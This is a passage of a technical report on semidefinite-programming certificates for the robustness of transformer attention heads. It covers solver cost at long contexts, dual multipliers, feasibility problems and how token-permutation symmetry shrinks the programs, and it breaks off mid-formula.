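These constraints connect every weight with every token, unlike those for the layers of a feed-forward network. Ataei therefore uses one large positive semidefinite matrix, although a weaker variant with $n$ smaller matrices would grow only linearly.

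### From 768 coordinates per token to 192

For $n$ tokens, the moment matrix would have side $1+769n$, with one row for the constant 1, one for each weight and one for each of the 768 coordinates of every token.

A head, however, reads a token only through its query, key and value vectors, which have 64 entries each. Changes to the token that leave all three vectors the same cannot affect the head, so 192 coordinates are enough. Ataei proves that this reduction is exact. Projecting a ball in 768 dimensions onto these 192 gives a ball of the same radius, and neither the true worst case nor the optimal value of the program changes. The side becomes

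$$1+(192+1)\,n=1+193n .$$

At any length this leaves about one sixteenth of the entries.

The same argument reduces the program further when the output direction $c$ is fixed. Each token other than the query then contributes only its key vector and its value along $c$, together 65 coordinates. The query token needs 129 because it also serves as a key. With the $n$ weights and the constant included, the matrix has side $65+66n$, which at 13 keys is 923 instead of 2,510, though the number of entries still grows like $n^2$.

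### Measured times and memory

Ataei solved the program whose matrix has side $1+193n$ for every head of GPT-2 small, using the commercial solver MOSEK on four processor threads. The matrix is symmetric, so the table counts only the entries on and above its diagonal.

| Keys | Side of the matrix | Distinct entries | Median solve time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 966 | 467,061 | 22 s |
| 9 | 1,738 | 1,511,191 | 115 s |
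| 13 | 2,510 | 3,151,305 | 382 s |

A power law fitted to the three times has an exponent of 2.97. Cubic growth is plausible, since the number of operations needed to factor a dense matrix is proportional to the cube of its side. But the exponent may not stay constant, since it is 2.8 between 5 and 9 keys and 3.3 between 9 and 13.

The solver used up to 18 gigabytes of memory, while one copy of the matrix at 13 keys takes only 25 megabytes, so most of the memory went to other data, such as the equations the solver sets up at each step. Memory use also depends heavily on how software passes the problem to the solver. With one modelling layer, a single instance at 9 keys exhausted 186 gigabytes because the layer turned every entry of the moment matrix into an equality constraint.

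### Longer contexts, by arithmetic

The next table extrapolates to longer contexts. Its figures are calculated, not measured, and assume a matrix side of $1+193n$, 8 bytes per entry, and running time that grows exactly cubically from the 382 seconds at 13 keys.

| Keys | Side | Distinct entries | One copy | Solve time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 19,301 | $1.9\times10^8$ | 1.5 GB | 2 days |
| 1,024 | 197,633 | $2.0\times10^{10}$ | 156 GB | 6 years |
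| 1,000,000 | 193,000,001 | $1.9\times10^{16}$ | 149 million GB | 5.5 billion years |

The times are rough because a small error in the exponent causes a large error in the time over such a long extrapolation. With the exponent 3.3 from the last two measurements, the estimate for 1,024 keys rises from 6 years to 19. The memory column is a lower limit for a solver that stores the whole matrix, since the measured solves needed far more memory than one copy takes. The smaller program with side $65+66n$ would reduce the 156 gigabytes at 1,024 keys to about 18, but at a million keys one copy of its matrix would still take more than 17 million gigabytes.

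Each solve also covers only one head, one position, one output direction and one text. GPT-2 small has 144 heads.

Interior-point methods, the usual algorithms for SDPs, need the full matrix because their intermediate solutions are dense and have no zero eigenvalues. *A Survey of Recent Scalability Improvements for Semidefinite Programming* (Majumdar, Hall and Ahmadi, 2019) describes an alternative for low-rank solutions, which writes the matrix as $UU^\top$, where $U$ has only a few columns, and stores only $U$. This is a drawback for certification because a certificate needs a number at or above the maximum of the relaxed program, while any matrix that satisfies the constraints gives a value at or below it.

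### Moment variables and multipliers

Such a number comes from the dual program, whose unknowns are multipliers. A small example shows the difference. Suppose $u^2\le4$, and we want an upper limit on $u$. The moment program has the variables $u$ and $U$, where $U$ stands for $u^2$:

$$\text{maximize } u\quad\text{subject to}\quad U\le4,\quad\begin{pmatrix}1&u\\u&U\end{pmatrix}\succeq0 .$$

The dual program looks for a limit $r$ and a multiplier $\lambda\ge0$ for which $r-u\ge\lambda(4-u^2)$ holds for every $u$. As an LMI this is

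$$\begin{pmatrix}r-4\lambda&-\tfrac12\\-\tfrac12&\lambda\end{pmatrix}\succeq0 .$$

For any $\lambda>0$, the smallest possible $r$ is $4\lambda+\tfrac1{4\lambda}$. The best choice, $\lambda=\tfrac14$, gives the exact limit 2, while $\lambda=1$ gives 4.25, a valid but loose bound. A solver can therefore stop early and still return a valid certificate, as long as its multipliers satisfy the LMI.

In general, a moment program has one variable for each distinct entry of its matrix, and the dual has multipliers for each constraint. Counting the constraints that Ataei lists, but leaving out the matrix condition, gives multipliers with about $788n+n^2/2$ numbers for one head. At 13 keys that is about 10,300 numbers, compared with 3.2 million moment variables. At 1,024 keys it is 1.3 million compared with 20 billion. Although the dual has fewer unknowns, the linear matrix inequality that the multipliers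 must satisfy still has side $1+193n$.

The two counts also explain why the modelling layer ran out of memory. An interior-point solver typically works with a square matrix that has one row for each equality constraint. With 1.5 million constraints at 9 keys, that matrix would take about 18,000 gigabytes if stored in full. *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming* (Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2020) reports that, for a network of $N$ neurons, interior-point methods generally need time that grows as $N^6$ and memory that grows as $N^4$. Ataei's direct formulation avoids this growth at short lengths because its number of constraints is nearly proportional to $n$. The $n^2/2$ part of that number comes from the condition that the product of any two weights is nonnegative, and it becomes the larger part beyond about 1,600 keys.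 The solve time could then grow faster than $n^3$.

Dathathri and colleagues avoid storing the matrix. Their method adjusts only the multipliers and estimates an extreme eigenvalue of the dual matrix from products of that matrix with vectors. Each product takes about as much computation as running the network forwards and backwards, and memory grows only linearly with the number of neurons. On a classifier for images of handwritten digits, the method certified 88% of the test images, compared with 1% for a linear relaxation. They tested the method on image networks but did not test it on attention.

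### All outputs in one program

So far the program bounds the output at a single position. Combining $n$ separate certificates would bound the whole sequence, but the result can be very loose. Suppose every token attends only to itself and the value matrix is the identity. Changing the input by $\delta$ in Frobenius norm then changes the output sequence by exactly $\delta$. Any single output can also move by $\delta$ if the whole change falls on its token, so each certificate must allow for $\delta$. Adding the squares of these $n$ bounds and taking the square root gives $\sqrt n\,\delta$, which is 100 times too large at 10,000 tokens.

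A joint program avoids this because all outputs must come from the same changed input. It needs only one copy of the $192n$ token coordinates, but every query has its own attention weights. Without a mask there are $n^2$ weights, so the moment matrix has side

$$1+192n+n^2 .$$

Beyond 192 tokens, the weights take up more rows of the matrix than the token coordinates do, and the number of distinct entries approaches $n^4/2$ as $n$ grows. At 1,024 tokens, the matrix has 1,245,185 rows, and one copy takes about 6,200 gigabytes. A causal mask leaves $n(n+1)/2$ weights, which reduces that copy to about 2,100 gigabytes. For large $n$, the mask reduces the number of entries to about a quarter. At a million tokens, even the masked program has about $10^{23}$ entries.

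The number of multipliers can be much smaller here too. The quadratic constraint that Fazlyab and colleagues give for the softmax needs only $n$ multipliers, one per query. Limits on each weight need on the order of $n^2$, and conditions on each pair of weights need on the order of $n^4$. A proof with few multipliers is usually looser, and its matrix still has on the order of $n^2$ rows if it keeps the weights as separate unknowns.

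Solving the $n$ positions separately takes less memory, because the programs can run one after another. Under a causal mask, the programs have 1, 2, and so on up to $n$ keys. If solver time grows cubically, solving them all takes about $n/4$ times as long as solving the last one. At 1,024 tokens, that is about 1,500 years of solver time for one head, by the same extrapolation as before.

### Programs without an interior

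Interior-point solvers have difficulty with programs that are not strictly feasible, as well as with large ones. A program is strictly feasible if some matrix with only positive eigenvalues satisfies all its constraints. Such a matrix lies in the interior of the set of positive semidefinite matrices, while matrices in the set with a zero eigenvalue lie on its boundary. Interior-point methods approach the solution through the interior, using a penalty that becomes infinite at the boundary, so they have no proper path to follow if the constraints rule out every matrix in the interior.

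*Interior-Point Vanishing Problem in Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Verification* (Ueda, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2025) describes a second problem. A solver tests whether a solution is optimal by comparing the values of the moment program and its dual. If both programs are strictly feasible, their optimal values are equal. Otherwise the optimal values may differ, so the solver's test for when to stop may fail, and rounding errors can lead it to a wrong value.

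The moment program for attention has no interior at any context length, because every allowed matrix $X$ has a zero eigenvalue. The corresponding eigenvector $v$ has $-1$ in the position of the constant, 0 for every token coordinate and 1 for every weight. The first entry of $Xv$ is $-1+\sum_j a_j$, which is zero because the weights sum to one. The other entries are zero because the products of any unknown with all the weights must add up to that unknown.

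Ataei recommends replacing one weight by 1 minus the sum of the others, which removes this zero eigenvalue and one row of the matrix. Facial reduction methods are more general and search for such directions automatically. Ueda and colleagues note that these methods require solving further SDPs and do not always restore strict feasibility.

The certificate must also hold when the solver is inaccurate. In a preliminary run on small artificial heads, the solver's upper limit was too low in 230 of 60,154 cases, where an actual input produced a larger output. Ataei therefore takes only the multipliers from the solver and computes a valid bound from them, with an allowance for their errors and for rounding. This works even without strict feasibility. On GPT-2 small, the resulting bound exceeded the solver's dual value by a median of only $2\times10^{-7}$. The method also allowed lower solver accuracy,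 which cut the solve time by a factor of five.

In feed-forward networks, the feasible set of the semidefinite program (SDP) can lose its interior as layers are added. One cause is a neuron whose output is zero for every allowed input, which forces a zero onto the diagonal of the matrix. Ueda and colleagues checked for strict feasibility in ReLU networks with 20 neurons per layer, using 512-bit arithmetic. On images of handwritten digits, the solver completed 98% of the checks at 8 layers, 18% at 10 and none at 16. In a second experiment with an ordinary solver, two earlier SDP methods solved none of the problems at 12 layers. Removing the upper and lower limits on the hidden neurons let the solver finish all problems at 12 layers and 66% at 16.

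Long contexts can cause a similar problem in attention because many weights become very small. The smallest eigenvalue of a matrix is at most its smallest diagonal entry, and the entry for a weight near $1/n$ is about $1/n^2$, or $10^{-12}$ at a million keys. Rescaling the weights would correct this, but the exponential constraints also cause trouble. Ataei found that these constraints made the solver stop too early when some weights were tiny, and so drops the constraints for keys whose weight cannot exceed $10^{-6}$. The certificate remains valid, and the bound on its gap grows by at most $n\times10^{-6}$ times the full range of the values. That is 0.0013% of the range at 13 keys, but it can be the whole range at a million keys.

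## Can token-permutation symmetry shrink the LMI?

Token-permutation symmetry can shrink the LMI if the program treats all tokens alike. For one attention head of GPT-2 small with 1,024 keys, it reduces the matrix from about 20 billion distinct entries to 93,799, in two blocks whose size does not depend on the context length. The reduction does not change the certified value, so a bound that grows like $\sqrt n$ will still grow at that rate.

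To treat tokens alike, the program must allow the same set of vectors for each one, such as a ball of radius $R$. The head must also ignore token order, which rules out causal masks and position encodings.

No published work appears to use symmetry to shrink an attention LMI. Ataei shrinks the program by discarding directions that do not affect the head, and Xue and colleagues shrink the LMI of a feed-forward network by using its zero blocks. The closest use of symmetry is in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026), which studies training and uses permutations of a graph's vertex labels, rather than of tokens, to reduce whole weight matrices to eight numbers. The formulas and counts for attention below are therefore new derivations from a general theory.

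### Averaging a solution

*Symmetry groups, semidefinite programs, and sums of squares* (Gatermann and Parrilo, 2004) gives the general theory. Suppose that reordering the tokens in any feasible matrix $X$, which reorders its rows and columns, gives another feasible matrix with the same objective value. Let $\bar X$ be the average of all $n!$ reorderings of $X$.

- $\bar X$ satisfies every linear constraint of the program, because an average of feasible matrices does.
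- $\bar X$ has no negative eigenvalue, because $v^\top\bar Xv$ is an average of nonnegative numbers for every vector $v$.
- $\bar X$ has the same objective value as $X$.
- $\bar X$ is invariant, which means that reordering the tokens leaves it unchanged.

Every feasible matrix therefore has an invariant counterpart of equal value, so a solver can search only invariant matrices. Averaging also preserves other convex constraints, including the exponential cones that Ataei uses for the softmax. The solver doesn't need to compute the average, which for 1,024 tokens would have 1,024! terms, a number with 2,640 digits.

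The argument needs convexity. Gatermann and Parrilo discuss the polynomial

$$x^4+y^4+z^4-4xyz+x+y+z,$$

which stays the same when its variables trade places. Its minimum, about $-2.11$, occurs at $(0.988,-1.102,-1.102)$ and the two reorderings of this point. At the average of these three points, where every coordinate is about $-0.405$, the value is only $-0.87$.

Attention has lopsided worst cases as well. In the construction of Castin and colleagues, one token sits opposite all the others. A moment matrix can still represent such an input symmetrically, because averaging acts on products of tokens and not just on the tokens. Take the scalar tokens $(1,-1,-1)$ and average the moment matrices of the three arrangements:

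$$\bar X=\begin{pmatrix}1&-\tfrac13&-\tfrac13&-\tfrac13\\-\tfrac13&1&-\tfrac13&-\tfrac13\\-\tfrac13&-\tfrac13&1&-\tfrac13\\-\tfrac13&-\tfrac13&-\tfrac13&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The first row contains the constant 1 and the average value of each token. No single input has this moment matrix, but any symmetric quadratic expression keeps its value. For example, the square of the sum of the tokens is $3\cdot1+6\cdot(-\tfrac13)=1$, the same as in every arrangement.

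### From n token blocks to two

Let each token contribute $m$ rows, so that the matrix consists of $n\times n$ blocks of size $m\times m$. In an invariant matrix, all diagonal blocks equal one matrix $A$ and all other blocks equal one matrix $B$. (In this section $A$ and $B$ are blocks of the program, not the head's score matrix or a limit on its scores.) Swapping two tokens exchanges a block with its transpose, so $B$ must be symmetric. With $I$ for the identity and $J$ for the all-ones matrix, this gives

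$$X=I\otimes A+(J-I)\otimes B=\begin{pmatrix}A&B&\cdots&B\\B&A&\cdots&B\\\vdots&\vdots&\ddots&\vdots\\B&B&\cdots&A\end{pmatrix}.$$

The symbol $\otimes$ means that each entry of the left matrix multiplies a full copy of the right one.

Two kinds of vectors reveal the eigenvalues of $X$. If a vector has the same part $w$ for every token, then $X$ turns each part into $\big(A+(n-1)B\big)w$. If its parts $w_1,\dots,w_n$ add up to zero, then the parts other than $w_i$ add up to $-w_i$, so $X$ turns part $i$ into $(A-B)w_i$. Every vector is the sum of one vector of each kind, and the two are perpendicular. Therefore

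$$X\succeq0\quad\text{exactly when}\quad A-B\succeq0\ \text{ and }\ A+(n-1)B\succeq0 .\tag{4}$$

For three tokens with $m=1$, $A=1$ and $B=b$, the conditions are $b\le1$ and $b\ge-\tfrac12$. The token part of the matrix above has $b=-\tfrac13$, which satisfies both.

Ataei's program for GPT-2 small has $m=193$ rows per key. With 1,024 tokens, the token part of the matrix has 197,632 rows and about $2\times10^{10}$ distinct entries. Together, $A$ and $B$ have only $193\cdot194=37{,}442$ distinct entries, and they would have the same number with a million tokens, because $n$ appears only as a coefficient.

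Restricting the search to invariant matrices leaves 37,442 unknowns, but a solver that ignored condition (4) would still have to keep a matrix with 197,632 rows positive semidefinite. Majumdar and colleagues note that the largest semidefinite constraint largely determines how much computation an SDP requires, so most of the time saved comes from using smaller blocks. Gatermann and Parrilo prove that a change of coordinates that produces such blocks exists for every finite group of symmetries. The solver needs only one copy of each repeated block, and here $A-B$ would otherwise appear $n-1$ times. Gatermann and Parrilo add that removing repeated eigenvalues also makes the computation more stable.

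The factor $n-1$ could cause numerical trouble at a million tokens. Using the blocks $S=A+(n-1)B$ and $T=A-B$ as the unknowns removes it from the matrix conditions, which become $S\succeq0$ and $T\succeq0$. Then $n$ appears only in the linear constraints, through $A=\tfrac1n\big(S+(n-1)T\big)$ and $B=\tfrac1n(S-T)$.

### A program with one query

Ataei's program reads the output at one position. The query token at that position affects every score, so it cannot trade places with the other keys. The remaining $N=n-1$ keys are interchangeable. The constant 1 and the query token form a border around them:

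$$X=\begin{pmatrix}C&D^\top&\cdots&D^\top\\D&A&\cdots&B\\\vdots&\vdots&\ddots&\vdots\\D&B&\cdots&A\end{pmatrix}.$$

The same change of coordinates shows that $X\succeq0$ exactly when

$$A-B\succeq0\qquad\text{and}\qquad\begin{pmatrix}C&\sqrt N\,D^\top\\\sqrt N\,D&A+(N-1)B\end{pmatrix}\succeq0 .$$

The factor $\sqrt N$ appears because $N$ equal parts of length 1 form a vector of length $\sqrt N$. Gatermann and Parrilo work out the smallest case, with one fixed index and two interchangeable ones:

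$$\begin{pmatrix}a&b&b\\b&c&d\\b&d&c\end{pmatrix}\succeq0\quad\text{exactly when}\quad\begin{pmatrix}a&\sqrt2\,b\\\sqrt2\,b&c+d\end{pmatrix}\succeq0\ \text{ and }\ c-d\ge0 .$$

For GPT-2 small, the border has 194 rows, so the blocks are 387 × 387 and 193 × 193, with 93,799 distinct entries in total. The unreduced program has about 208,000 times as many at 1,024 keys. If the program uses only the coordinates that matter for a fixed output direction, the blocks shrink to 197 × 197 and 66 × 66.

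The reduced program has a side of 387, the same as the unreduced program for a head with two keys. If time grows with the cube of the side, Ataei's 22 seconds for five keys implies about two seconds for the reduced program at any context length, compared with six years for the unreduced program at 1,024 keys.

The saving also leaves hardly any reason to accept Ataei's weaker variant of the relaxation. That variant uses $n$ smaller matrices, each up to $386 \times 386$. When the keys are interchangeable, the full program needs little more than one matrix of that size.

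#### The other constraints

The constraints on the softmax shrink in the same way. All interchangeable keys share one average score and one average weight $\alpha$, so two exponential cones replace $n$: one for the query token as its own key and one for all other keys. If $\alpha_0$ is the weight of the query's own token, the condition that the weights sum to one becomes

$$\alpha_0+N\alpha=1 .$$

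Roughly $n^2/2$ conditions require the product of two different weights to be nonnegative, and these reduce to two. One covers the product of the query's own weight and any other weight, and the other covers the product of any two of the remaining weights.

*Facial Reduction for Symmetry Reduced Semidefinite and Doubly Nonnegative Programs* (Hu, Sotirov and Wolkowicz, 2020) applies this simplification on a much larger scale to the quadratic assignment problem, which places facilities at locations to minimize the total cost of the traffic between them. For highly symmetric instances with more than 500 facilities, it handles a matrix with about 250,000 rows and 62.5 billion nonnegative entries. The unreduced attention program at 1,024 keys is of similar size, with 197,633 rows.

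Ataei's program still has no interior after symmetry reduction, because the zero eigenvalue reappears in the larger block. Ataei's remedy of eliminating one weight still works, but the weight must be the query's own, since eliminating any other would single out one key and break the symmetry. The larger block then has side 386. Another option is facial reduction, which Hu and colleagues show how to apply after symmetry reduction. They prove that symmetry reduction does not increase the program's singularity degree, the smallest number of facial reduction steps it needs.

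### All n² attention weights at once

A program for all outputs together contains every weight $a_{ij}$, where $i$ is the query and $j$ the key. Reordering the tokens now changes both indices at once. The moment matrix has an entry for every product $a_{ij}a_{kl}$, and in an invariant matrix this entry depends only on which of the four indices coincide, which gives 11 cases.

| Number of different tokens | Products |
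|---|---|
| 1 | $a_{ii}^2$ |
| 2 | $a_{ii}a_{ij}$, $\;a_{ii}a_{ji}$, $\;a_{ii}a_{jj}$, $\;a_{ij}^2$, $\;a_{ij}a_{ji}$ |
| 3 | $a_{ii}a_{jk}$, $\;a_{ij}a_{ik}$, $\;a_{ij}a_{kj}$, $\;a_{ij}a_{jk}$ |
| 4 | $a_{ij}a_{kl}$ |

The last case needs four tokens, so the count is 11 for every $n\ge4$ and 10 for $n=3$. *Permutation Invariant Gaussian Matrix Models* (2018) also gives 11 as the number of independent quadratic expressions in a random matrix that do not change when its rows and columns undergo the same permutation.

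After the change of coordinates, these 11 numbers fill four symmetric blocks. *Permutation invariant Gaussian 2-matrix models* (2021) derives three numbers from a block of side 2 and six from a block of side 3. The other two numbers each fill a block of side 1. *Permutation invariant Gaussian matrix models for financial correlation matrices* (2023) gives the same block sizes.

- **Side 2:** the total weight that tokens give to themselves, and the total weight that they give to others.
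- **Side 3:** how far a single token departs from the average in the weight it gives itself, the weight it gives out and the weight it receives.
- **Side 1:** what remains of the part of the weights that stays the same when $i$ and $j$ trade places.
- **Side 1:** what remains of the part that changes sign when $i$ and $j$ trade places.

These blocks occur $1$, $n-1$, $\tfrac12n(n-3)$ and $\tfrac12(n-1)(n-2)$ times in the full matrix. For four tokens, the counts are 1, 3, 2 and 3, and the blocks' rows add up to $2+9+2+3=16$, the number of weights.

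A concrete matrix gives a stronger check. With four tokens, take the quadratic form

$$\sum_{i,j}a_{ij}^2+t\sum_{i,j}a_{ij}a_{ji}.$$

Its 16×16 matrix multiplies the part that stays the same under a swap of $i$ and $j$ by $1+t$, and the part that changes sign by $1-t$. These parts have dimensions 10 and 6. In the reduced form, the 2×2 block has the eigenvalue $1+t$ twice. The 3×3 block occurs three times, each time with the eigenvalue $1+t$ twice and $1-t$ once. The 1×1 blocks contribute $1+t$ twice and $1-t$ three times. The totals are $2+6+2=10$ for $1+t$ and $3+3=6$ for $1-t$, which match the dimensions. The matrix is positive semidefinite exactly when $-1\le t\le1$, and we can check this from the four small blocks alone.

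The full program also contains the constant and 192 coordinates per token. The constant and the averages of the coordinates join the block of side 2, which grows to side $1+192+2=195$. The coordinates' deviations from their averages join the block of side 3, which also grows to side $192+3=195$. The two single blocks do not change. The table compares the three programs for GPT-2 small at 1,024 tokens.

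| Program | Rows before | Distinct entries before | Sides of the blocks after | Distinct entries after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token part only, all tokens interchangeable | 197,632 | $2.0\times10^{10}$ | 193, 193 | 37,442 |
| One query, other keys interchangeable | 197,633 | $2.0\times10^{10}$ | 387, 193 | 93,799 |
| All outputs, all tokens interchangeable | 1,245,185 | $7.8\times10^{11}$ | 195, 195, 1, 1 | 38,222 |

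Before the symmetry reduction, the program for all outputs has 40 times as many entries as the program for one query. After the reduction, it has fewer than half as many entries as the one-query program, because it treats all tokens alike.

This saving requires an objective that is also unchanged when tokens are permuted, such as the sum of all outputs along one direction. To bound the Frobenius norm of the outputs, the program must include the outputs as unknowns. For GPT-2 small, that adds 64 rows per token and enlarges the two large blocks from 195 × 195 to 259 × 259.

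### The certified value stays the same

Symmetry reduction is exact, so it can neither loosen nor tighten a certificate. A small example makes this visible. Let the tokens be single numbers and let the layer add them up. If the tokens change by $u_1,\dots,u_n$, a Lipschitz constant $L$ for the sum must satisfy

$$L^2\sum_iu_i^2-\Big(\sum_iu_i\Big)^2\ge0 ,$$

or $L^2I-J\succeq0$. This matrix has $A=L^2-1$ and $B=-1$. Condition (4) therefore requires $L^2\ge0$ and $L^2\ge n$, and the best constant is $\sqrt n$. Two inequalities between numbers have replaced an $n\times n$ matrix, and the answer still grows with $n$.

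Castin and colleagues' lower bound applies to the attention layer itself, so no valid certificate for the whole ball in the Frobenius norm can fall below it, however small the program used to compute it. They describe the bound's growth with context length as an obstacle to designing robust transformers without changing the architecture or fixing the input length.

Symmetry also does not close the gap between the certificate and the true worst case. Ataei studies heads with two tokens, each confined to a box, where one token supplies the query. He proves that if the score between the two tokens ranges over an interval of length between 1.12 and 2, no polynomial-time method can keep the gap below 1/200 of the output's range on every such head, unless P = NP. With only one token besides the query token, there is nothing to permute. The difficulty comes from the dimension of the token vectors,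 which the symmetry reduction does not change.

### Can one solution cover every length?

The reduced program has the same size at every length, but its coefficients depend on $n$, so it must still be solved separately for each length. Levin and Chandrasekaran (2023), in *Free Descriptions of Convex Sets*, study how such problems are related across dimensions. They call a description free if it uses only objects that are defined in every dimension, like the identity matrix or the all-ones vector. The set of possible attention weights for one query has a free description, since the conditions $a\ge0$ and $\sum_ja_j=1$ have the same form for any $n$.

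Their theory explains why the counts above stop growing. For instance, the linear maps from $\mathbb R^n$ to itself that commute with all permutations have the form $\alpha_1J+\alpha_2I$, with two free numbers for every $n\ge2$. More generally, Levin and Chandrasekaran prove that for spaces built from $\mathbb R^n$ by finitely many sums and products, the invariant positive semidefinite matrices have a description whose size is constant from some dimension on. This result covers the matrix of the joint attention program, because token coordinates are copies of $\mathbb R^n$ and attention weights form the product of $\mathbb R^n$ with itself.

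#### Multipliers that work for all n

A single certificate for all lengths needs more than a constant size. Suppose the multipliers of the dual program lead to blocks $A$ and $B$ that do not depend on $n$. Since

$$A+(n-1)B=(A-B)+nB,$$

condition (4) holds for every $n\ge1$ exactly when

$$A-B\succeq0\qquad\text{and}\qquad B\succeq0 .$$

If $B$ had a negative eigenvalue, the term $nB$ would eventually outweigh $A-B$. So two LMIs of fixed size can prove a bound for infinitely many lengths.

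In the sum example, $B=-1$, so this test correctly fails for every fixed $L$, because no constant bound holds at all lengths. The bound can also depend on $n$. With $L^2=\ell n$, condition (4) becomes $\ell n\ge0$ and $(\ell-1)n\ge0$, which $\ell=1$ satisfies at every length.

More generally, the bound and the multipliers can be polynomials in $n$, for example $L^2=\alpha n+\beta$. The task is then to show that a matrix of polynomials in one variable has no negative eigenvalue for any $n\ge n_0$. Substituting $n=n_0+x^2$ turns this into a condition on all real $x$. Gatermann and Parrilo point out that a symmetric matrix $S(x)$ of polynomials in one variable satisfies such a condition exactly when $y^\top S(x)y$ is a sum of squares of polynomials. One of their examples is

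$$S(x)=\begin{pmatrix}x^2-2x+2&x\\x&x^2\end{pmatrix},\qquad y^\top S(x)\,y=(y_1+xy_2)^2+(xy_1-y_1)^2 .$$

We can search for such a sum of squares with a finite SDP, so one computation could certify a growing bound at every length from $n_0$ on.

Ataei's program does not fit this form directly, because its bounds on the attention weights are not polynomials in $n$. The upper bound on a single weight has $n$ in its denominator, and the bounds on the logarithms of the weights contain $\log n$ when $n$ is large. If all scores lie between $-\kappa$ and $\kappa$, multiplying every weight by $n$ helps, because the bounds then approach $e^{-2\kappa}$ and $e^{2\kappa}$ as $n$ grows. But at lengths that matter in practice, the bounds are still far from these values, so a certificate for all $n$ would have to use simpler, looser bounds instead.

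*Any-Dimensional Polynomial Optimization via de Finetti Theorems* (2025) writes the objective for every dimension $n$ in terms of one fixed polynomial and derives lower bounds on the limit of the minimum values as $n$ grows. Reversing the sign of the objective turns these into upper bounds on a maximum, which a certificate needs. The method applies to polynomials, so one would first have to replace the softmax with polynomial constraints.

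#### What such a certificate could promise

A constant valid at every length must be at least as large as the largest Lipschitz constant at any length. In the Frobenius norm, this constant can be far too large to be useful for trained models, so a bound that grows with $n$ is more informative at practical lengths. In the max-over-tokens norm, inequality (2) already covers all lengths without an SDP.

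For an attention layer without a mask, a certificate for 1,024 tokens also covers 512, 256 and every other divisor of 1,024, even in the Frobenius norm. If the layer receives every token $k$ times, each output stays the same and also appears $k$ times. The input and output changes both grow by a factor of $\sqrt k$, so their ratio stays the same. The Lipschitz constant for $n$ tokens is therefore at most the constant for $kn$ tokens in the same ball.

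Zero-padding, one of Levin and Chandrasekaran's standard ways to relate dimensions, does not work in the same way because a token at zero still receives attention. For example, with scalar tokens 0 and 2, the query at 0 weights both equally and returns 1. Adding another 0 to the text changes the output to $\tfrac23$.

### Interchangeable parts in control theory

Control engineers have long used this kind of symmetry to certify networks of interacting systems. *Compositional Performance Certification of Interconnected Systems using ADMM* (2014) describes the underlying test. Each subsystem must satisfy a local dissipativity inequality, which limits how fast its stored energy can rise, given its inputs and outputs. One global inequality combines these local guarantees with the pattern of connections. Certificates for neural networks have the same structure, with a quadratic constraint for each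 neuron or softmax and one LMI for the whole network.

*Symmetry Reduction* (Arcak, Meissen and Packard, 2016) describes a network's connections as a graph. An automorphism is a permutation of the nodes that leaves the graph unchanged, and an orbit is a set of nodes that automorphisms can exchange. The method assigns one decision variable to each orbit instead of one to each node. A ring of identical nodes has one orbit, however many nodes it contains. A star has two, the hub and the outer nodes, which matches an attention head with one query and many interchangeable keys. The paper also proposes transformations that give a network more symmetry.

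In *Distributed control of systems over discrete groups*, Recht and D'Andrea extend control design by semidefinite programming to networks with any discrete symmetry group. They use the group to build a series of tests, each less conservative than the one before.

Symmetry can shrink the LMI even when the parts of a network are not identical. *Compositional Stability, Performance, and Safety Certification of Interconnected Systems*, a Berkeley dissertation, requires only that they share input-output properties, and it applies the method to a platoon of vehicles. Tokens in a real text differ, but a program can assign them all the same set of allowed vectors if that set is large enough to contain every token and its possible changes. The program is then symmetric and the certificate is valid, but the certificate may be looser because it also covers many inputs that no attacker could produce.

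## Which transformers have that symmetry, and what remains when it breaks?

An attention layer in an encoder such as BERT has the full symmetry if the certificate allows every token the same set of vectors. Causal masks, position encodings and a fixed prompt each remove some or all of it. At best, tokens can then be swapped only within groups, and each additional group enlarges the program about as much as one additional token would.

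### What a reordering must leave unchanged

For the averaging argument of Gatermann and Parrilo to apply to attention, a reordering of the tokens must meet three conditions:

- The layer responds to reordered inputs by reordering its outputs in the same way.
- Tokens that trade places have the same set of allowed vectors.
- The certified quantity has the same value before and after.

The last condition depends on which outputs matter. Reordering the tokens doesn't change the Frobenius norm of all outputs, but the output at one position stays the same only if that position keeps its token. *Breaking Symmetry When Training Transformers* (2024) notes that without a mask, the prediction for token $n+1$ does not change when tokens 1 to $n-1$ are reordered. So $(n-1)!$ of the $n!$ reorderings preserve the prediction, which is the case of one query and interchangeable keys.

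### Encoders and absolute positions

A transformer without a mask or position encodings meets the first condition at any depth. *On the Geometry of Positional Encodings in Transformers* (2026) proves this by induction. Each block compares tokens only through inner products, so reordering its inputs reorders its outputs in the same way, and the same argument applies to the next block.

Most encoders add a position vector $p_i$ to the word vector at position $i$. If word vectors $e_1$ and $e_2$ swap positions, the layer's inputs change from $e_1+p_1$ and $e_2+p_2$ to $e_2+p_1$ and $e_1+p_2$. These are different vectors, so a certificate that starts from the word vectors loses the symmetry.

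A certificate that starts at the attention layer can keep the symmetry, because the positions are already part of the token vectors and the layer's computation does not depend on the order of those vectors. The theorems of Castin and colleagues are of this kind and use the same ball for every token. A single attention layer of BERT therefore has the full symmetry on that ball, although BERT as a whole is sensitive to word order.

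### Causal masks

Under a causal mask, each position has a different number of visible keys, so any reordering of the positions changes the mask. Symmetry therefore does not reduce the 721,409 rows in a program for all outputs of a GPT-2 small head at 1,024 tokens.

The mask has less effect on a program for one output in one layer, because the last query can attend to every token and the order of those tokens doesn't change its output. *Position Coupling* (2024) proves that a one-layer decoder without position encodings predicts the same next token for any two prompts that contain the same tokens and end with the same one. The program therefore still reduces to two small blocks, as long as all keys other than the query's own share one set.

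By the cubic extrapolation used earlier, solving one such program for each of 1,024 positions would take about half an hour per head instead of 1,500 years. The total of the $n$ separate bounds can still be $\sqrt n$ times too large.

#### Why a second layer removes the rest

*Why Are Positional Encodings Nonessential for Deep Autoregressive Transformers?* (Irie, 2025) compares the sequences $(a,b,c)$ and $(b,a,c)$. In the first layer, the last position attends to the same set in both cases, but the first position attends only to $a$ in one sequence and only to $b$ in the other. The second layer attends to these different results, so its output at the last position can differ.

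Numbers make the effect visible. Let both layers attend evenly to all visible tokens and pass on their average. For the tokens $(-1,1,0)$ the first layer returns $(-1,0,0)$, and for $(1,-1,0)$ it returns $(1,0,0)$. The last output is 0 in both cases after one layer, but after two layers it is $-\tfrac13$ for the first sequence and $\tfrac13$ for the second. In general, the last output of the second layer is

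$$\tfrac{11}{18}x_1+\tfrac{5}{18}x_2+\tfrac{2}{18}x_3 ,$$

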